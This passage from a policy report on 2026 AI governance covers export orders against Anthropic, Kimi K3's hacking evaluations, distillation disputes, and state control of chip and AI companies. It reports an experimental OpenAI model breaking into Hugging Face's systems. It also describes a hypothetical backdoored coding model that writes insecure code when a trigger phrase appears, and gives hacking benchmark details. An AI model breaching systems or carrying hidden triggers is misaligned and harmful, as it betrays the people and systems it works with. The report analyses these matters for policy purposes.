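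Export law was also poorly suited to the danger that Sacks described, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The order worked as a safety recall only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have complied by leaving the supposed cyber weapon available to every American while barring its own foreign engineers from working on it.

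It is also unclear which technical evaluation supported the order. Kessler told Congress that such evaluations are the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, officials either had other evidence or acted before CAISI had finished its work.

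More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Defenders use models to find flaws before attackers do, so removing a good model can leave software less safe. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5 if a hostile group had gained access to it. Even then, the government could have cut off that group and let the other partners keep their access.

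Anthropic warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release new models. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A published scale would have let the department explain why it acted, though the company whose model is in question should not set it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also lacks proportionate remedies. With them, it could have ordered Anthropic to block one type of request or to limit Fable 5 to identified customers while it worked on a fix.

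Critics also expect such orders to push customers towards other countries' models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that buyers will accept inferior technology rather than lose access, and that overly strict controls encourage other countries to develop substitutes. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground. Eighteen days is too short to show a shift in customers' behaviour, especially as they could still use Anthropic's older models. The risk is more serious with customers choosing a model to build on for years, who may prefer open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because no government can shut those off remotely.

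### The executive order on review before release

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the letter, that set up a voluntary review of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* followed months of argument within the administration about the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes how the review should work:

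- A developer submits a new model, and the government measures its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
- If the model exceeds a threshold, the government designates it a "covered frontier model".
- The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

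An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The benchmark covers only cybersecurity, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model for the review.

Anthropic could not have used this process for Fable 5, because agencies had 60 days to design it and the company launched the model after seven. But the June letter made the process less voluntary in practice for other developers. On the day of the partial exemption, another AI developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government. At the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step.

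Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the order as voluntary only in form. After Kessler's answer, a developer that declines the review has to consider whether it will receive a letter like Anthropic's.

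Anthropic's commitments go further than the order. It will give officials early access to a model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to help the government's testers, and provide computing power for their research. The department dropped the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. More testing before release could catch dangerous flaws earlier, so the episode may improve safety even if the original order was unjustified. But a company negotiating to get its best product back online can't easily refuse unreasonable requests.

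An official said in August that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could prevent Britain's AI Security Institute from testing the next American model before release, as it tested Fable 5.

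## Kimi K3 and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

The order against Anthropic worked quickly because Claude Fable 5 ran only on servers the company controlled. No government can withdraw Kimi K3 in the same way. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the weights come with a custom licence. Moonshot can sue a company that breaks the terms, but it cannot disable copies that others have downloaded.

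### Copying is cheap and running is not

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 million bytes a second, so downloading them takes

2.8 × 10¹² ÷ 125 million = 22,400 seconds,

or a little over six hours. Running the model costs far more, because the weights have to sit in the memory of AI chips. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs

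2,800 ÷ 141 = about 20 H200s

before it can answer a single question. At $27,000 each, those chips cost about $540,000. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve the number of chips, with some loss of quality, while a busy service needs many more. Users who cannot afford to buy the chips can rent them by the hour.

Chip controls therefore limit the use of K3 only where chips are hard to get, mainly in China. They also make such models harder to train, but a developer has to train a model only once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 10,000 H100s about two months at 40 percent of their top speed. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone else can download the trained model instead of repeating that work.

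Controls on access have even less effect, because K3's users don't need Moonshot to serve them and US export rules generally exclude published software.

### What British and American testers found

Four days before K3's weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It uses two exercises to test the model's hacking ability.

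ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scores how far the model gets with each flaw, from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

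The other exercise, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
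| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The samples are small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and no successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The average step is better evidence that K3 was well behind.

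The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, an attacker was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The testers gave K3 its initial access. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

Another caveat is that the tests may understate how dangerous K3 is. The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal using K3 gets all the ability shown in the table, while one using an American model first has to get past its filters. The practical gap is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest. Anyone with the weights can also train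 K3 further on hacking, so its July score is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI had already found that open models were catching up in hacking this year.

Open weights help defenders too. In July an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Hugging Face investigated the breach with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines because the safeguards on hosted models blocked the work, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

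### Who uses Chinese models

In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the congressional report that gives this figure. The figure excludes companies that run the weights on their own machines, but it also excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter users are also probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model. The Chinese share of all American use is likely to be much lower than 60 percent.

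The report followed a seven-month inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which found Chinese models "widely used across the American economy". It examined three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. It told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and that it reaches the Chinese ones only through approved US providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.
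- Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, has approved several families of Chinese models.

All three said they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. A company that needs 10 billion tokens of output a month would pay $400,000 at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, and about $13,000 at a thirtieth of that price. Few customers will save that much, since 30 times is the largest gap and a cheaper model may need more attempts to get an answer right. But the potential saving helps explain why nearly half of the founders who replied to a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products.

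### Why Chinese developers publish

Chip limits give Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights, because customers can then run the models on their own chips instead of relying on the developer's. ChinaTalk notes that developers short of compute also often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which a very large model activates only a few of its parts for each token. This reduces the computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory, so these models suit a cloud company with plenty of chips better than a small office.

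But the chip shortage is probably not the main reason Chinese companies release open weights. Meta popularised open weights in the United States with no comparable shortage. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access online, so they have some capacity to serve foreigners. ChinaTalk puts more weight on the Chinese companies' position as followers who gave up revenue to win trust, recognition and users. Airbnb, for example, would rather not send customers' messages to a server in China, and with open weights it does not have to. Moonshot would face that reluctance even if it had unlimited chips.

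The House committees also call open release a deliberate state strategy, backed by government money, to make other countries dependent, and say that China has begun to collect the revenue. A Center for a New American Security report (CNAS, 2026) argues that wide use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing. The committee chairmen compare the models to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it then cost billions of dollars.

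Models are easier to replace than telecom equipment, which weakens the comparison. A carrier has to send people to replace equipment on a mast, but a company can often change models by editing a setting and retesting its software. Beijing also cannot switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. It could stop new versions, which would hurt companies like Anysphere that have invested in adapting a Chinese model, but they would have time to adapt another model.

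### Distillation

American developers say that some of this low-cost progress came from distilling their models, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match all these probabilities. Developers with only online access usually see just the finished text, so they train the student to make that text more likely. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent and "Lyon" 6 percent, matching probabilities teaches the student both numbers at once, whereas training on the text shows it only "Paris" and so takes many more examples. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps.

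Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, which Anthropic has accused at least three of the largest Chinese developers of doing. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, under 0.2 percent of the 10 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. The answers could not replace ordinary training, but they could improve a model considerably at the end of training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples.

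The House committees go further, saying that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities taken from American models. Their report says federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This is evidence of copying, but it does not establish how good the models would have been without it.

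The case against DeepSeek is older. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP called it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation. The America First Policy Institute points out that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and a model trained on them can learn to identify itself the same way. In material published with a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the web pages it used contained them.

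K3's test results are consistent with the distillation accusation but do not prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at exploits. This would make sense if safeguards on American models blocked answers about hacking, because K3 could not have learned from the blocked answers. A shortage of compute could also explain the weakness.

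Attempts to stop distillation have added to the mistrust. In March Anthropic added code to Claude Code, its programming tool, to detect users in China or linked to Chinese AI developers. Anthropic said it would remove the code after a developer found it, and Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

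Distillation matters for export controls because it lets a developer benefit from computing power it doesn't have. The teacher model's owner has already used that computing power to discover good answers, so the student model's owner pays only for the answers and a much shorter training run.

### American proposals and their opponents

Restrictions on the government's own use came first and have met the least resistance. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies (The Independent, *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025). An order made public in October 2026 barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to federal contractors, and to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

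The administration has also considered measures aimed at private companies. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. K3 and staff changes revived the idea, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The options include sanctions on Chinese developers, official security warnings, and legal liability for American companies that host the models. Treasury and White House officials have discussed requiring companies that use Chinese AI to say so on their websites. In response to the disclosure plan, China's embassy said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

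The threat of regulation is already having some effect. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so there is also a commercial reason to switch.

Opponents of a ban organised within days of K3's launch. On 22 July Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that cutting off foreign open models would be a "tax on intelligence" for American start-ups. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others argued in another letter that open models strengthen competition and may help safety. Most of the large signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft hosts them, and Singh points out that Nvidia benefits when American companies buy chips to run Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, in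 turn, would gain from a ban. OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open weights, but the New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

The security case is least clear about hidden behaviour. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. For instance, a developer could train a coding model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Uren finds this part of the report vague and notes that any AI system could carry the same risk. DoorDash treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks each model file against a digital fingerprint. A match shows that nobody altered the file after its release, but not that the original is safe.

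### What a ban could reach

A source at a Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that lawmakers might consider a ban on downloading and using Chinese models. Such a ban would work best against large, visible companies. K3 needs at least ten or twenty expensive chips, so most American users reach it through a cloud company that would obey the law. Banks, hospitals and government contractors would obey too. A ban could therefore remove most overt commercial use of the largest models fairly quickly. It would work less well against small models that run on one computer.

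A ban would do little to stop hacking. Existing copies would remain on drives all over the world, and foreign attackers and domestic criminals would ignore an American law. Defenders who obeyed the law would lose the tool that Hugging Face used.

Adapted models also make a ban difficult to apply. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a version hosted in Europe. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, and after enough further training a model may show little sign of its origin. If the law covered every model derived from a Chinese one, companies would need to prove the origin of each model they use. Otherwise, they could easily avoid the ban by changing the weights slightly.

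The House committees' other main proposal addresses the reason for demand for Chinese open models. The committees found no American open model competitive with them on price and performance, although Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published open models. The committees propose a national programme with public computing power, government purchases and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, which would in effect permit domestic distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist helping competitors. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

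### Beijing may close the models itself

China can stop the release of its next open-weight model more easily than the United States can, because it has authority over the companies that publish these models. In mid-2026 its commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's top models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

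The draft would require a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on a measure such as performance or usage. The first threshold is the same as in the cancelled American Diffusion Rule, and the largest Chinese training runs have reached only about a fifth of it. The second is more restrictive. K3 and three other Chinese models exceed it, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

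The draft would not restrict K3's published weights, because it excludes technology already in the public domain, but it might restrict those of K3's successor. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let an export proceed once the company had registered it. The rule would then mainly give officials advance notice and a procedure they could tighten later. Developers have reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, or to keep new ones just below 2 trillion parameters.

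A temporary duty to register exports already applies, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says its scope is unsettled. The rest of the controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A source told Reuters that China expected to adopt the proposal by the end of the year.

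The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It may also want to keep the technology in China. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, says in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* that China's leaders prefer companies to keep research onshore and sell access abroad. The draft would broadly allow foreigners to use Chinese models over the internet.

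That business needs far more chips than publishing does, and many Chinese developers rent theirs abroad. The draft would treat putting a covered model on an overseas server as an export, and automatic licences would be possible only where the Chinese company owns the equipment. The November US rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad without a US licence. If Beijing pushes its developers towards closed services, US chip controls will limit their foreign sales more than they limited the spread of K3.

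## State ownership and direction of chip and AI companies

Beijing can restrict the next Kimi model because its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company subject to Chinese law. Other governments have also begun to use their authority over companies more directly. Since August 2025, the US government has bought nearly a tenth of Intel, the Dutch government has invoked emergency powers over the chipmaker Nexperia, and the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. The size of a government's stake in a company did not reliably indicate how much control it had.

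The table lists the main instruments, roughly from least control to most.

| Instrument | What the state gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Conditions attached to the money | CHIPS Act grants to Intel |
| Share of revenue | Income, but no say in decisions | 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from licensed H20 sales, 2025 |
| Equity stake | Shares, usually with votes | 9.9 percent of Intel, 2025 |
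| Special voting share | A board seat or veto out of proportion to the shares held | 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 |
| Blacklisting or compulsory contract | Power to cut a company's sales or order it to supply | The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, 2026 |
| Seizure of control | Power to block or reverse the company's decisions | The Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 |

### The US stake in Intel

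In early August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, whom he called conflicted. On 22 August he announced that the government was taking 10 percent of the company, as Price and Liedtke (2025) reported for the Associated Press. It bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for

433.3 million × 20.47 = about $8.9 billion.

Intel closed at $24.80 that day, according to Tom's Hardware (2025), so the government had a paper gain of about $1.9 billion.

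The government paid for its stake of nearly a tenth of Intel with money it had already promised the company. Manufacturing Dive reports that $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel got the $5.7 billion sooner under the deal, which mattered because it had lost $18.8 billion the year before.

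The government got few rights in return. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). It can buy another 5 percent at a discount if Intel sells most of its manufacturing business. Intel could still sell if its shareholders accepted the dilution, though TBPN Digest (2025) calls the option a de facto veto. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. It may therefore have less formal control over Intel as a shareholder than it had when it was giving grants.

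Intel warned shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could cause "adverse reactions" from foreign customers and partners, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* (2025). The stake also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it writes export rules for Intel's competitors and profits if Intel does well.

Intel's results so far are weak evidence about the effect of the government's stake. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel less than a month after the deal, so the government's involvement did not deter every partner. Intel has since beaten TSMC to market with a product from the 2-nanometre generation, but its engineers had been developing that process for years before the deal.

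### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and electronics rather than AI processors. The US added its Chinese parent, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025).

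The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explained that the order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued. For up to a year, Nexperia needed his approval to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions. According to the law firm CMS, the ministry's reasons were that Nexperia was not honouring earlier agreements with it and that the company's knowledge and production capacity might move to China.

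The Dutch state never took ownership of Nexperia, although newspapers called its intervention a seizure. Wingtech lost control through a separate case that other Nexperia directors brought before the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The court suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. According to the court's explanation, published by Rechtspraak, the minister's order played no role in its decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) agrees that the chief executive's conduct seemed unrelated to geopolitics, but calls it "no small coincidence" that the emergency law was applied to a company in such a sensitive sector.

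China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors. Nexperia relied on them to assemble and test its chips, and the Dutch government's power over the head office did not extend to their factories. Carmakers around the world soon ran short of chips.

In November, after talks with China, the ministry suspended its order (Saha, 2025, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*). The Chinese sites had partly resumed deliveries by December. But the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*). These measures, made under ordinary company law, kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia for longer than the ministry's emergency order did. They were also harder for Beijing to bargain away because the Dutch government could not withdraw them.

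### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

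On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct companies to meet defence needs. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, even though the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use.

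On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, so it remains unclear whether that law can force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model.

Hegseth's formal designation used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

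| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

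In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract.

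The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Anthropic by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public criticism, had caused the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. In the National Law Review's view, the ruling could even cover a software company able to cut off access for non-payment.

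The sabotage argument is weak on the evidence before Lin. Anthropic could not change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. But testing cannot cover every situation, and a refusal trained into a future model could appear at a bad moment. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

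Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling blocked the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

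The blacklisting failed to change Anthropic's terms. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since its exclusion, so it could evidently manage without the Pentagon. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

### How Beijing directs its companies

The Chinese government owns large parts of the country's chip industry. State investors are among SMIC's biggest shareholders, and the national chip fund also holds shares in the memory maker YMTC. State investment gave both companies money for factories that private investors might have refused to finance. It has also led to waste and crime, and in 2022 Chinese authorities began investigating the fund's president for corruption.

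The Chinese state often needs very few shares to gain influence over internet and AI companies. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The U.S. government owns 9.9 percent of Intel but appoints no directors. The United States has also used a special share, which it took in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025.

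The Communist Party also has a presence inside private companies, because its constitution calls for a party branch wherever three or more members work. A branch may do little in ordinary times, so its existence is weak evidence of control. Chip purchases are better evidence, because Chinese companies wanted millions of American chips and officials discouraged or blocked most of the purchases. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

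Beijing also claims authority over some companies that have left China. Manus, a developer of AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. A founder who expects such a review has less to gain from moving abroad, and a foreign buyer has to allow for the risk that Beijing will object.

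### Pressure and voluntary promises in Washington

American presidents cannot normally choose who runs a private company, but Trump has tried to do so at both Intel and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance, six days after saying it did not intend to bring him back. The directors had other reasons to reconsider, since Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang resigned, but they also knew that the administration decides which chips Nvidia may export. The White House had no reported stake in Nvidia, yet it had more influence over the company's leadership than the Intel deal gave it over Intel's.

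On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

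A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. It might still fear a blacklisting, or a licence requirement like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Those threats make companies more likely to keep a voluntary promise, but officials can also use them to make demands unrelated to safety. A law with published duties and a right of appeal would be harder to misuse.

### Should there be a single national project?

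Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He expected leading researchers to move to a secure site and thought their companies might take part much as defence contractors do. No such project existed by early December 2026.

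Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) came closer to predicting what has happened. It called a full takeover unlikely and predicted that the government would gain control gradually through a mixture of narrower powers. One reason to expect this is cost. Imposing a licence requirement by letter costs the government almost nothing, whereas at a valuation of $900 billion, a tenth of Anthropic would cost $90 billion, ten times what the government paid for its share of Intel.

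*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concluded that merging Western efforts would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Belfield instead proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one country or by technology companies alone.

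Security is one of the better arguments for a merger. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND and says that no AI company in 2024 reached the third level, which is needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A single site would be easier to guard than several. Forethought replies that a government project would be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. The government can also improve security without a merger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, although clearance for classified work does not prove that a company can protect its model weights from foreign spies.

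A merger could also speed up development by pooling chips. Suppose four equal companies combined theirs, giving the project four times as many as each had alone. The computing needs of large models double every six to ten months, according to estimates cited earlier, so a fourfold increase would equal 12 to 20 months of growth. But the project would gain this only once, and only by taking chips away from customers and other research. It would also lose the benefit of competition, since no other team would be trying a different approach in case its own failed. Belfield's point about cost is more persuasive over the long term. He expects that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100s, while the world had the equivalent of about 20 million in May 2026.

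The Anthropic dispute supports Forethought's worry about power. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and sue because it was a private company with other customers. Researchers in a government project could resign, but they could not stop the government from using the model for surveillance. Hegseth had a fair point that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces fight, but no single company has that power when there are several suppliers, as the Pentagon showed by turning to OpenAI. A single project would leave the government dependent on one organisation, even if the state nominally owned it.

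The effect on international racing is the hardest to predict. A single American project would stop American companies from cutting corners to beat each other, and two governments could perhaps negotiate limits more easily than a dozen companies. But China would probably see an official American project as a threat and start its own, just as it answered chip controls with mineral controls. Belfield proposes bringing in allies from the start and leaving agreements with adversaries until the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects. Allies would then have to rely on Washington for the most capable models, and after the June order against Anthropic they would probably insist on holding some of the chips and weights themselves.

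## Sovereign AI programmes outside the United States and China

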